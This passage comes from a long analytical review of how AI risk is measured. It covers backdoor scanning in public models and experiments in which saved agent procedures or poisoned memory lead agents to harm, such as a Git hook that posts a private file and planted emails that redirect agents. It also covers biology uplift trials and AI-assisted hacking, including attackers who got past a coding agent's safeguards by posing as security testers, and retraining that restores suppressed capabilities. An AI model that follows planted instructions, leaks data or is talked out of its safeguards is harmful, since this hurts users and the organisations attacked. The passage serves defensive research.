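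None of these studies drew a representative sample of public models. Microsoft's evaluation included 13 clean models, but their purpose was to check for false alarms. A tester who finds a hidden trigger in a particular model has identified a hazard, but the studies give no basis for judging whether a typical model has one. This is a serious gap because calculating risk starts with the probability that the disposition exists.

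### What would settle the matter

More blind audits would show how often testers find dormant dispositions. People outside the audit team would need to plant several kinds of behaviour, including some triggered by topics or combinations of conditions. They would also need to include models with nothing planted, to measure how often auditors raise false alarms. The organizers should record what access each team had, because access seems to have mattered a lot in Anthropic's audit.

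Surveys of public models could then show how common the behaviours are. Microsoft designed its scanner for large public collections, and it needs no further training of the model, so such a survey should be feasible for backdoors with fixed phrases. The share of models that a scanner flags is not the answer, because it includes false alarms and leaves out the backdoors that the scanner misses. The standard correction, which epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests, is:

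true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose researchers scan 10,000 public models and flag 160, or 1.6%, using a scanner that blind audits have shown catches 60% of backdoors and wrongly flags 1% of clean models. The true share of models with backdoors is then (1.6 − 1) ÷ (60 − 1), or about 1%, which is roughly 100 models. The scanner would have caught about 60 of them, and the other 100 flagged models would be clean. But if the false-alarm rate were 1.6%, the same result would be consistent with no backdoors. A test on 13 clean models is too small to distinguish between those two false-alarm rates, but a test on several thousand would be large enough.

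The detection rate holds only for the kinds of backdoor that the audits included. If every planted backdoor was triggered by a fixed phrase, a survey that finds almost no backdoors in public models could still have missed all those triggered by a topic. The scanner also needs a model's weights, so the companies that own the most widely used closed models would have to scan them themselves or let an auditor do it.

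## How often do unsafe stored artifacts lead to harm?

An unsafe file is easier to study than a backdoor in a model's weights. A researcher can read the file, log when an agent opens it and see what the agent does next, so one experiment can measure the hazard and the harm separately.

In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, the August 2026 study with the Git hook, Mao and colleagues gave agents a long series of tasks, let them save procedures, and then tested whether the unsafe procedures affected later work. The tasks ran in isolated environments with fake passwords and outside addresses that led nowhere. "Harm" in this study therefore means that an agent did something that would have caused damage in real use.

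### What the experiment records

The test has 25 episodes, each with seven blocks of three tasks, for 525 tasks in all. Blocks 1, 3 and 5 contain malicious requests that read like ordinary work, and blocks 2, 4 and 6 contain related but harmless ones. After each of the first six blocks, a program called an evolution method reviews what the agent did and updates its saved procedures. The three tasks in block 7 are harmless and test whether the earlier harm carries over.

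Before those last tasks, the researchers copy the saved procedures into a new session and leave everything else behind, including the chat history and working files. They had also checked that an agent with no saved procedures could do the harmless tasks safely. So if an agent does harm in the new session, the saved procedures are the most likely cause.

The study records writing, retrieval and execution separately. For writing, a language model rates the saved procedures regardless of what the agent did with them, so a dangerous procedure counts as dangerous even if the agent never uses it. For retrieval, the software logs which procedures the agent loaded for each task. For execution, a different language model uses a transcript of the agent's actions to rate whether the agent achieved the harmful goal.

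In the Git-hook episode, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code saved 12 procedures, 7 of them unsafe. It retrieved an unsafe one in only one of the three final tasks, where it wrote the hook that posts the private file. The judge scored that procedure 5 out of 5 for unsafe content, the worst possible score, and 4 out of 5 for how legitimate it would look to a reviewer. The agent also did the useful part of all three tasks, so it would have received full marks on a test of usefulness alone.

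### Fifteen of 21 combinations

Mao and colleagues tested 21 combinations of agent and evolution method: four agents with five methods each, plus one agent with its built-in method. The agent wrote unsafe procedures in all 21 combinations, retrieved one in a new session in 19, and did harm in that session in 15 (14 according to a second judge).

These counts show only whether something ever happened, and the rates varied a lot. With a method called EvoSkill, each of the four agents did harm in 25–31% of the final tasks. With another method, SkillOpt, none of them did harm, although all four had written unsafe procedures.

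In a control experiment, the researchers replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, and the average rate of harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. This suggests that the malicious tasks caused the harm. Even a few may be enough. In a further test of two combinations, the rate was 35.3% after three malicious tasks and 41.3% after nine.

The direction of the results is more reliable than the exact percentages, which could easily be quite different if the study were repeated. In that further test, the two combinations caused harm 16.0% of the time before any malicious task, compared with about 4% in the control experiment. One of them, Claude Code with the AutoSkill method, had a rate of 16.0% in the main experiment and 34.7% in the further test, apparently with the same number and order of malicious tasks.

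Another limit is that all four agents ran on one model, MiniMax-M2.7. Without any saved procedures, they carried out roughly 44–65% of the malicious requests, and a model that refused more of them would presumably have less unsafe work to save. Half of the 18 learning tasks were malicious by design, a far larger share than most users would send. The researchers also built the episodes around three patterns that had already produced unsafe procedures or harm in trial runs, so it is not very surprising that every combination wrote some unsafe procedures.

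The automated judges are a smaller worry. On 450 transcripts, the second judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators 93.6% of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other.

### The chain, and a misleading division

For a single later task, the route from a saved procedure to harm is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(harm through a saved procedure) = P(unsafe procedure written) × P(retrieved, given written) × P(harm, given written and retrieved)

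The last factor is how often exposure leads to harm. The study tested mitigations on the agent OpenClaw with two evolution methods. Without mitigation, OpenClaw retrieved an unsafe procedure in 35.3% of the final tasks and did harm in 21.3%. Dividing 21.3 by 35.3 suggests that about 60% of unsafe retrievals led to harm, but this estimate may not be reliable.

But the 21.3% covers all the final tasks, including those in which the agent retrieved nothing unsafe. Turning the percentages for each method back into numbers of tasks shows the problem:

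| Evolution method | Final tasks | Tasks with unsafe retrieval | Tasks with harm | Harm ÷ retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoSkill | 75 | 34 | 11 | 32% |
| EvoSkill | 75 | 19 | 21 | 111% |
| Both | 150 | 53 | 32 | 60% |

The 111% figure for EvoSkill can't be a probability, so at least two of the harmful EvoSkill tasks must have had no recorded unsafe retrieval. At most, all 19 EvoSkill retrievals and 11 of the AutoSkill ones led to harm, which is 30 of 53 retrievals, or 57%. The true rate could therefore be anything from zero to 57%, and the 60% figure is slightly above that maximum. Calculating the true rate requires the number of tasks that had both an unsafe retrieval and harm.

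An agent can do harm without a recorded unsafe retrieval in several ways. In the Git-hook episode, OpenAI's agent Codex did harm in one final task although the log showed no unsafe retrieval. Mao and colleagues think the procedure reached Codex through text loaded into its working context. A judge may also have scored the responsible file just below the threshold for "unsafe". An agent occasionally does harm even with no saved procedures, as OpenClaw did in 1 of 75 tasks.

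Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MemSecBench*, avoided this problem by following the same malicious content through every step. They tested 310 cases in which an attacker gets a false or dangerous instruction into an agent's memory. For example, a supplier's document gives payment details that are valid only until June 30, the agent saves them without the date, and in July it pays an invoice to the wrong account. The averages over 24 combinations of agent, memory system and model were:

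| Step | Share of all cases | Share of cases that passed the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| The agent writes to its memory | 91.1% | 91% |
| The malicious content is in what it saved | 84.2% | 92% |
| The agent recalls it in a later task | 76.1% | 90% |
| It influences what the agent decides | 53.7% | 71% |
| The harmful consequence follows | 50.3% | 94% |

About 60% of the cases with malicious content in memory led to the harmful consequence. This matches the 60% above only by coincidence, since that figure is a share of the cases where the agent retrieved the content. More cases dropped out when the agents decided whether to act on what they had recalled than at any other step, so that step may be a good place for a safeguard.

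A model that stores malicious content less often can also be more likely to cause harm once the content is stored. In OpenClaw's own memory system, GPT-5.5 stored the malicious content in 77% of cases and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 96%. Once stored, the content led to harm 74% of the time with GPT-5.5 and 61% with DeepSeek. The overall rates of harm were almost equal, at 57% and 59%, so inspecting only the memory files would have made GPT-5.5 seem much safer than DeepSeek when it was not.

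These rates come from laboratory tests. Chen and colleagues wrote the later tasks to give the agent a natural reason to recall the stored content, so the 90% figure for recall doesn't measure how often an agent would recall such content in an office.

### Safe tools and harmless notes

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) found that agents can also do harm when the stored tool itself is sound. In each of 25 cases, they gave an agent two similar tasks. The first was harmless, such as unpacking an archive into a folder, and the agent could save the tool it made. The second involved a security risk, such as an archive with a file path that points outside the folder and could overwrite a system file.

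On average, eight models behaved unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks. In 34.5%, the saved tool had a security flaw. In the other 31.0%, the tool was secure but the agent used it unsafely, usually by leaving out a check. A perfect scan of the saved tools would therefore have missed nearly half of the unsafe behaviour.

The 65.5% is not an estimate of everyday risk, because the researchers chose each pair of tasks to expose a particular kind of flaw, a language model judged the results, and the models date from 2024 and 2025. They also tested whether agents would turn downloaded code with hidden malicious parts into tools. The best of six models refused only 7.3% of the time, but 69% of the time after the researchers told it to check whether the code was safe. Such an instruction is easy to add, so how often agents acquire unsafe tools probably depends a lot on how people set up the agents.

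Ordinary notes can also cause harm. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that faced no attacker. In one example, an assistant at a medical practice saves notes about one diabetic patient and later includes them in a reply to another. The harm comes from retrieving the notes for the wrong person, not from any fault in the notes.

In another experiment, the researchers gave agents a saved procedure that could expose passwords and varied only the amount of unrelated, harmless material in memory. The exposure rate rose with the amount of material in all seven combinations of model and platform. If this holds more widely, no single rate describes how often an unsafe file leads to harm, because the risk rises as the agent's memory fills up. But the experiment used only 20 test procedures, so an exposure rate of 10% means two failures.

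Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, found that experience from harmless tasks alone can still make agents less safe in high-risk situations. Mao and colleagues' control experiment might suggest that agents with only harmless experience are safe, but its results are compatible with this finding because its final tasks were harmless. An agent that has learned to complete tasks may cause no harm until someone asks it to do something dangerous.

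### Agents that never saw the hazard

An agent can pass a safety test because it recognized a hazard or because it never came across it. Lia and Dipta (2026) separated these explanations in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*. They planted hazards in a simulated set of apps, such as an email from a friend telling the agent to use a different password from the one its user chose. These hazards came from other people's messages rather than the agent's own files, but the measurement problem is the same.

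For each run, the researchers recorded whether the hazard's text reached the agent and whether the agent then did what it asked. The averages for 16 models, when all the hazards were present together, were:

| Hazard | Reached the agent | Agent complied, all runs | Agent complied, runs it reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the user changes the task | 77.4% | 37.1% | 46.2% |
| Planted text asks for an unrelated action | 56.0% | 10.2% | 19.5% |
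| Text asks for a change in an app outside the task | 64.7% | 18.0% | 23.9% |

Agents that saw the planted text resisted it about 80% of the time. The rate over all runs is higher, about 90%, but about half of that apparent resistance comes from the 44% of runs in which the text never reached the agent. More capable models came across more of the hazards because they read more of the available material. A more capable model could therefore do more harm than a weaker one even if it were no more likely to act on the planted text it read.

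The same may be true of saved files. Al-Tawaha and colleagues found that harm rose faster in memory systems that searched widely and kept notes for a long time than in one that relied on recent notes.

Lia and Dipta also show that an unsafe action doesn't always do damage. In one test, an app returned an error that didn't say whether a change had gone through, so the agent needed to check before trying again. Agents mishandled this about half the time. In 41.3% of those cases the change went through twice, as when someone accidentally pays a bill again, but in 51.2% the app refused the repeated request. Any estimate of how often stored items lead to damage therefore also needs to include how often something outside the agent stops the harm.

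The researchers partly determined how often the agent encountered the hazard. In 195 of the 206 scenarios, they added a sentence telling the agent to read the user's texts or emails, so that it would be likely to find the hazard.

### What each position would report

Mao and colleagues also tested their own mitigation, SafeEvolve, and the test is relevant to all three positions on what to count. When an evolution method proposes a procedure, SafeEvolve uses one language model to find unsafe passages and another to delete or narrow them without adding anything. Later, it ranks procedures by usefulness and risk, and retires any that have contributed to harm twice. The researchers compared SafeEvolve with an existing security tool, SecureClaw, and with a version that judged procedures only by usefulness.

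| Mitigation | Saved procedures rated unsafe | Final tasks with unsafe retrieval | Final tasks with harm | Final tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 35.3% | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| Usefulness only | 26.1% | 30.7% | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| SecureClaw | 22.5% | 24.7% | 4.7% | 60.0% |
| SafeEvolve | 18.8% | 8.7% | 4.0% | 40.7% |

Someone who counts hazards would report that SafeEvolve halved the share of unsafe procedures, from 37.4% to a still substantial 18.8%. They would also worry about the unsafe procedures that SkillOpt wrote on OpenClaw, which had very broad instructions, even though the agent never retrieved them in the new session.

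Counting only harmful tasks would show a fall from 32 to 6 and no problem with SkillOpt. SecureClaw, with 7 harmful tasks, would look almost as good as SafeEvolve, although the agent retrieved unsafe procedures nearly three times as often with SecureClaw. A strict count of actual harm would be zero, because the experiment hurt nobody.

Someone who counts risk would also need to know how many real tasks resemble the final ones and how much each harmful result costs. Suppose a company's agent does 2,000 tasks a month, 10 of them resemble the final tasks, and each harmful result costs €5,000. At the harm rates measured in the laboratory, the risk is about €10,700 a month without mitigation and €2,000 with SafeEvolve. SafeEvolve would also leave about one more of the 10 tasks unfinished, since it reduced completion from 53.3% to 40.7%. A gentler version of SafeEvolve completed 52.0% of tasks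 and did harm in 5.3%, and many companies would probably prefer it.

The usefulness-only version is the best evidence that exposure can be a poor measure of harm. It reduced unsafe retrieval only slightly, from 35.3% to 30.7%, but harm fell by more than half. An evaluator who used retrieval as a proxy for harm would have concluded that this version hardly worked.

Deleting unsafe files can reduce the hazard count more than it reduces the danger. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which removing harmful procedures recovered little of an agent's lost performance, because the agent had already built new procedures on them. Removing those newer procedures as well helped more. Cleanup can also destroy useful information. When Chen and colleagues asked agents to repair their memories, the agents removed the malicious content in 86.3% of cases,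 but they removed it and kept everything they needed in only 56.1%. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) recommend testing an agent again after it has resumed learning, because blocking one harmful action doesn't show that its cause is gone.

### What field data would settle

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) measured the hazard in the field by examining 31,132 procedures, known as skills, that people had published for others' agents to use. According to *SkillProbe* (2026), 26.1% of them had at least one vulnerability, while the original study found high-severity problems in 5.2%. *Agent Skills in the Wild* warns that the 5.2% figure may be too low because the sample left out skills that had already disappeared from the web.

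A stricter definition gives a far smaller number. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) started from 98,380 skills and confirmed by their behaviour that 157 were malicious, or about 0.16%. The two figures are compatible because a vulnerability can be an honest mistake, but a headline could call either one the share of "unsafe" skills. Marketplaces' automated scanners also flag a high share of skills, which *Context Matters* (2026) notes could mean either many malicious skills or many false alarms.

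None of these percentages is a rate of harm. To measure that rate, a company that runs agents would need to link each version of a saved item to every task that loaded it and to what happened afterwards. Leaving a known unsafe file in place to see what happens would be wrong, but the company could search its archives for files that were unsafe before anyone noticed, then use its logs to count how often agents opened them and with what result. People would need to check a random sample of those tasks, because some harms, such as a leaked password, may have gone unreported.

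The company would also need a comparison without the file. When Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran an email agent on messages from the energy company Enron, violations accumulated over time both with and without memory, because the emails were changing. Anyone who watched only the agent with memory might have blamed memory for all the violations. The company could replay the harmful tasks in an isolated environment with the file removed and count how many still go wrong.

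Measuring a low rate of harm well would take many retrievals. Suppose 1% of unsafe retrievals lead to harm. A company with 500 unsafe retrievals would expect about 5 harmful cases, a count consistent with a true rate anywhere from roughly 0.3% to 2.3%. With 10,000 unsafe retrievals and 100 harmful cases, the range would narrow to about 0.8–1.2%. Few companies are likely to have 10,000 on their own, so they would probably have to pool their records and agree on what counts as an unsafe file.

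## Do capability scores predict real misuse?

A company that runs agents can, at least in principle, use its logs to trace damage back to an unsafe file that an agent retrieved. Nobody can do the same for damage involving a model's knowledge of virology or hacking, because most of the steps between the model's answer and the harm involve people and places that the developer never sees. People who count hazards treat a high score on a dangerous task as a warning, while those who count harm want to know how often damage has followed such scores.

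Several things have to happen in between, and they differ a lot between biology and computer crime:

| Step | Making a dangerous virus | Breaking into a company's network |
|---|---|---|
| Someone wants to do it | Very few people | Many people, since it can pay well |
| They get access to a capable model | Through a company's service, or by downloading one | The same |
| The model helps them | It plans the work and explains what went wrong | It finds weaknesses, and may carry out the attack itself |
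| They overcome the remaining obstacles | They need a laboratory, materials and hands-on skill | They need time, some money and a way in |
| Defences fail | DNA screening, police, public health | Software updates, monitoring, backups |

A benchmark score is evidence about only the model's side of the third row. If the table is right, the same rise in scores should lead to misuse much sooner in computer crime than in biology, where the obstacles in the other rows are harder to overcome.

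The rows are not independent. A model that makes an attack look easy may tempt people who would never have tried it alone, so a higher score can also raise the number in the first row. Some harm also occurs without an ill-intentioned person. For example, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so while taking a test.

### What an uplift trial measures

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, a position paper from January, argue that uplift on harmful tasks should be a core measure of AI safety. They recommend at least three conditions: people working with search engines and other existing resources, the model working alone, and people working with the model. Their main measure is a ratio:

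U = performance of people with AI ÷ performance of people without it

Suppose 20% of people complete a task with a search engine and 50% complete it with a model's help. U is then 50/20, or 2.5. If the model completes the task 70% of the time by itself, people using it succeed less often than it does alone. A trial that didn't also test the model by itself wouldn't show this.

Such trials include a person who may ask the wrong question or misread the answer, which a benchmark leaves out. They also have a comparison group and can produce a result before anyone gets hurt, unlike incident records. But because the researchers recruit the participants and give them the model, a trial doesn't measure how many people want to do harm, and it usually doesn't test whether defences would stop them.

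The ratio has a weakness when few people succeed. If nobody in the comparison group completes the task, U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign that the model has given people an ability they lacked, which deserves the closest scrutiny. But in a trial with ten people per group, one lucky participant could make U infinite.

Trials have to use a harmless substitute for the real task, so Vaccaro and colleagues suggest scoring tasks on features such as complexity and required expertise, then checking whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on similar ones. This seems sensible, but the full check in their appendix also requires measuring uplift on the dangerous task, which nobody can ethically do for a real weapon. They would also accept a correlation of 0.25, which means uplift on the substitute would explain only about 6% of the variation in uplift on the dangerous task.

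Methods for measuring uplift are unsettled. In a review of nine earlier evaluations, four did not state a sample size and only one released its data. Anthropic's trials of a single model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gave uplift ratios of 2.1, 1.5 and 1.32 on different occasions, although the first two trials used the same kind of task, drafting a plan to acquire a bioweapon. Saying that a model "gives twofold uplift" therefore means little without specifying the task and the participants.

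*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always show. In one of the nine evaluations, teams planning a hypothetical biological attack scored slightly lower with AI than without it (U = 0.94).

### Novices at a computer

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, as METR (2026) recounts. Two studies, one at a computer and one in a laboratory, then tested whether people without training could make use of such models.

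In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science background worked on the written questions, and 47 with science and programming backgrounds worked on the coding tasks. Some had only ordinary internet access, while others could also use several models from 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

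Average accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a large effect that amounts to a ratio of about 3.4. The researchers describe this as "4.16× more accurate", a phrase that other papers have repeated, but 4.16 is the ratio of the odds. On the troubleshooting test that o3 had done so well on, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while experts without AI scored 22.2%.

Most of the evidence comes from the ten people who answered the written questions, alternating between working with and without AI. The assignment was not random. They also knew which condition they were in, which could explain some of the fivefold difference but probably not all of it.

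AI made no clear difference on one task, a long exercise in designing a virus experiment. Novices without it scored 58.2%, and those with it scored 53.4%. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they had given every participant the key scientific paper. If so, much of the models' value on such a task lies in finding the right source. However, the researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help.

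Nearly 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the safeguards barely hindered them. This is worrying, but the evidence is indirect, because the researchers relied on what participants wrote about their work and did not compare models with and without safeguards.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial, which had a different result. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area with almost no laboratory experience. From June to August 2025, the participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions using a harmless virus in tasks that model reverse genetics, which means producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to models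 from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off, and the other 76 access to only the internet. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). More of the AI group grew cells successfully, 68.8% against 55.3%, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers also divided the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group reached the step.

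The trial could have missed a real benefit from the models. Because hardly anyone finished, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, Hong and colleagues calculate. When they pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

How reassuring this trial is depends on how much uplift would be dangerous. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect worth worrying about, and want trials to have a 95% chance of detecting it. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, that takes roughly 50 to 60 people per group. This trial was large enough, and its results make a fivefold effect look unlikely for those models and novices. Detecting a doubling just as reliably would take more than 500 people per group, so the trial shouldn't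 much reassure anyone who thinks that doubling the number of capable bioterrorists would be a disaster.

Other researchers doubt that statistical power is the right goal. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot in which ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory worked with or without an OpenAI reasoning model. Its designers recommend describing in detail how people use a model rather than testing whether uplift occurred, partly because regulators don't currently need a yes-or-no answer from such studies. But developers with capability thresholds have to make a yes-or-no decision before a release, and they can't learn how often a thousand people would succeed from a detailed description of ten.

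The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes the most recent trial. Reflection, the company that makes Beam, asked a small number of novices to plan the reconstruction of a virus with either Beam or Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot that anyone can download. Graders looked for 14 elements that a workable plan should contain. The Beam group produced fewer plans that scored above zero, and its best plan scored lower than the Kimi group's best. This suggests that releasing Beam gives people little help that they can't already get. It doesn't show that either model is safe, because the trial had no group working without AI and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory.

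### Why the two settings disagree

One explanation is that biology depends on tacit knowledge, skills that people learn by doing and can't easily put into words. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense because someone learning to handle cells would rather watch a demonstration than read about it.

But tacit knowledge was probably not the main obstacle everywhere. Experts had expected cell culture to be hard because it relies on tacit knowledge, yet more than half of the novices managed it using only the internet. This supports *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), which argues that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak defence.

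Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026) re-examined the transcripts in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that the models also frequently gave incorrect advice. The AI group had particular trouble with assembling DNA, which required the models to analyse genetic sequences and recommend the right fragments and chemicals. Participants with AI first requested materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to request the right ones. Models from 2026 advise more accurately, the paper found, so the laboratory result may already be out of date, although better advice counts as uplift only if novices can use it successfully.

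A bottleneck can hide a real improvement in one part of the work. Suppose AI raises the chance of growing cells from 55% to 69%, but only 12% of the people who get that far complete the remaining work, with or without AI. The overall success rate rises from 6.6% to about 8.3%, which is about one more success among 76 people. Written tests rarely have this structure, since a wrong answer to one question doesn't stop anyone from attempting the next.

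Novices may also not know how to use the models well. In the computer study, models working alone often beat novices who had access to them. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2% and novices with AI scored 25.3%. In the laboratory, people who used AI more were not significantly more successful at growing cells. Experts usually write benchmarks in technical language, and a novice may not know the right words or recognize a bad answer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, suggests that for this reason, people with basic university training in biology could gain more than complete novices. If so, trials of novices would miss the people the models help most.

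Automation could narrow the gap by reducing the need for people with laboratory skills. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on which leading models match or beat human experts, includes a demonstration in which an OpenAI model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, which then assembled DNA. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes a more ambitious system in Shanghai, where agents turn ordinary requests into experiments. People still had to build the laboratory, prepare its chemicals and deal with some equipment failures, and the Shanghai study did not test how much the system would help a novice.

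Results from computer-based tests therefore seem to be a poor guide to what novices could do in a laboratory in mid-2025, and a better guide to where AI might help next. They are most informative about misuse in fields where all the work is done on a computer.

### Hacking, where the record is longer

Cybercrime is the obvious example. In July 2026, the British and American government institutes that test AI models published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), shortly after Moonshot launched the model and before it was due to release the weights. In one test, models attacked a simulated company network through a long series of steps ending in data theft. According to TechInformed, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, previously the most capable downloadable model at such tasks, and 28.5 for the leading American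 models.

The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access to the network. That conclusion is more useful than the score because it covers other rows of the table, including what the attacker must supply and how weak the defences must be. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* adds that the model's safeguards did not block the offensive work.

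The security company Irregular found a similar limit on some of its own tests, described in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Kimi K3 was much more reliable over long sessions than earlier downloadable models, but in some runs it did relevant research on software flaws without turning it into a working attack.

Developers' threat reports describe misuse of their models that they caught. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organizations and extort them. In November 2025, it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the same agent against about 30 targets that September and broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80–90% of the work. The attackers got around the agent's safeguards by pretending to be security testers.

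In February 2026, Amazon's threat intelligence team reported that a less skilled attacker, a Russian-speaking criminal or small group, had used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries. The attacker relied on exposed login pages and weak passwords, and tended to move on from better-defended targets. AI seems to have increased the number of attacks the attacker could attempt much more than it helped with any difficult one, and a benchmark of difficult attacks would not have measured that increase.

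Some tests showed high scores before misuse occurred, but others did not. Before the attacks of 2025, models could already solve many of the puzzles that security students practise on, so those scores gave warning. But Irregular notes that every publicly evaluated model still scored 0% on CyScenarioBench, a harder test, at the end of 2025, after the Chinese group had used AI to break into real organizations. A model that scores zero on a hard test can therefore still be useful to criminals. This is probably because a model usually takes such a test alone, whereas the group's human operators chose the targets and approved the important decisions.

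Threat reports have serious gaps of their own. A company can report only the misuse it catches among its own users, and no company logs the use of models that people run on their own computers. The reports also lack a comparison group. The Chinese group could presumably have attacked some of those targets without AI, so the number of victims does not measure uplift.

Still, the pattern fits the table. Cyberattackers have plenty of motive and few physical obstacles, and misuse appeared while the models were far from finishing hard attacks alone. We can't run a comparable test for biology, because large biological attacks were extremely rare before AI. Several years without one would be unsurprising whether or not the models had made them easier.

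### Capability that is removed or only suppressed

A model may also be misused despite a low score because it still has the capability. Developers often suppress a capability by training a model to refuse certain requests or to do badly on them, but much of the knowledge can remain in the weights. Someone who downloads the model can often restore the capability with a little more training, as Bowen and colleagues did when they retrained Llama 3 to stop refusing.

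A developer removes a capability by ensuring that the model never learns it, or by erasing it so thoroughly that an attacker would have to teach it again almost from scratch. A model can get the same score if the developer has only suppressed the capability. To tell which has happened, testers can train the model on a modest amount of the missing material and compare it with a similar model that never had the capability. If the first model improves much faster, the capability was only suppressed.

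In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), the best-known experiment on removing dangerous knowledge, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered material relevant to biological weapons out of the training data of fairly small models. The models resisted extensive attempts to teach them the missing knowledge far better than models that had received only later safety training. But they could still use dangerous information when the researchers put it in the prompt. Removal therefore protects less when a model can search the web or an attacker already has the right documents.

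Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, Moonshot tried to reduce the model's hacking ability by removing security-related material from two stages of its later training. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the released version solved 81% of the tasks on Moonshot's own hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with the material left in. The earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%.

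The cuts raised the failure rate from 9.5% to 19% but prevented only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. One reason may be that hacking uses many of the same skills as ordinary programming. Moonshot kept the general coding tasks, and a model that gets better at finding bugs will also get better at finding the ones attackers exploit. Facts about particular pathogens are probably easier to separate from the rest of biology. The new model also builds on Kimi K3, so leaving material out of later training could not remove knowledge already in Kimi K3.

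In the test described in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the model received a program's source code and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and had three attempts to take control of the program. Real attackers may have to find the flaw without a hint, and some of their targets will already have installed the fix. The 81% is strong evidence that the model can provide expert help with part of an attack, but it is not the chance that an attack succeeds.

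Moonshot defends the release by arguing that Kimi K3.1 Pro does not extend what the best available models can do. Constantin reports that, by Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's downloadable V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test. Moonshot's argument about marginal risk is reasonable, but every developer that stays just behind the leader could make it, and the level of capability available to everyone would keep rising. Moonshot has since published the weights, so anyone with enough computing power can now try to train the missing skills back in. The cost of that retraining matters more for future misuse than the 9.5-point drop, and comparing scores doesn't measure it.

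### Forecasts that could turn out wrong

After an attack, people can easily argue either side of whether benchmark scores predict misuse by choosing a benchmark on which scores rose beforehand or one on which they stayed at zero. Forecasters could prevent this by registering predictions before a model's release and scoring them later.

The institutes' assessment of Kimi K3 would have been a good opportunity to test whether scores help predict misuse. One forecaster could have used the test results to estimate the probability that, within a year, investigators would publicly document at least five break-ins in which the model carried out most of the steps. Another could have estimated the same probability without seeing the results, using only the likely number of users and the record of past attacks. If the first forecaster were consistently more accurate over many releases, the scores would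 be adding information about misuse.

The Brier score is a standard way to compare forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. Suppose there are ten releases, and serious misuse follows three of them. A forecaster who gives every model a 30% chance of misuse gets a Brier score of 0.21. A second forecaster, who relies on capability tests, gives four models a 70% chance and the other six a 10% chance. If all three cases of misuse involve models rated at 70%, the second forecaster's score is about 0.08, which would be good evidence for the tests. But if a forecaster who knew only how many people used each model did equally well, the tests would have given no advantage over that information.

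A good warning may lead the developer to strengthen its safeguards and prevent the misuse, which would make the warning look wrong. Forecasters should therefore estimate the probability of misuse under each set of safeguards the developer might choose, and the organizers should score only the estimate for the set it used. Someone other than the developer also has to decide whether misuse occurred, particularly for downloadable models, where the evidence will come mostly from victims and investigators.

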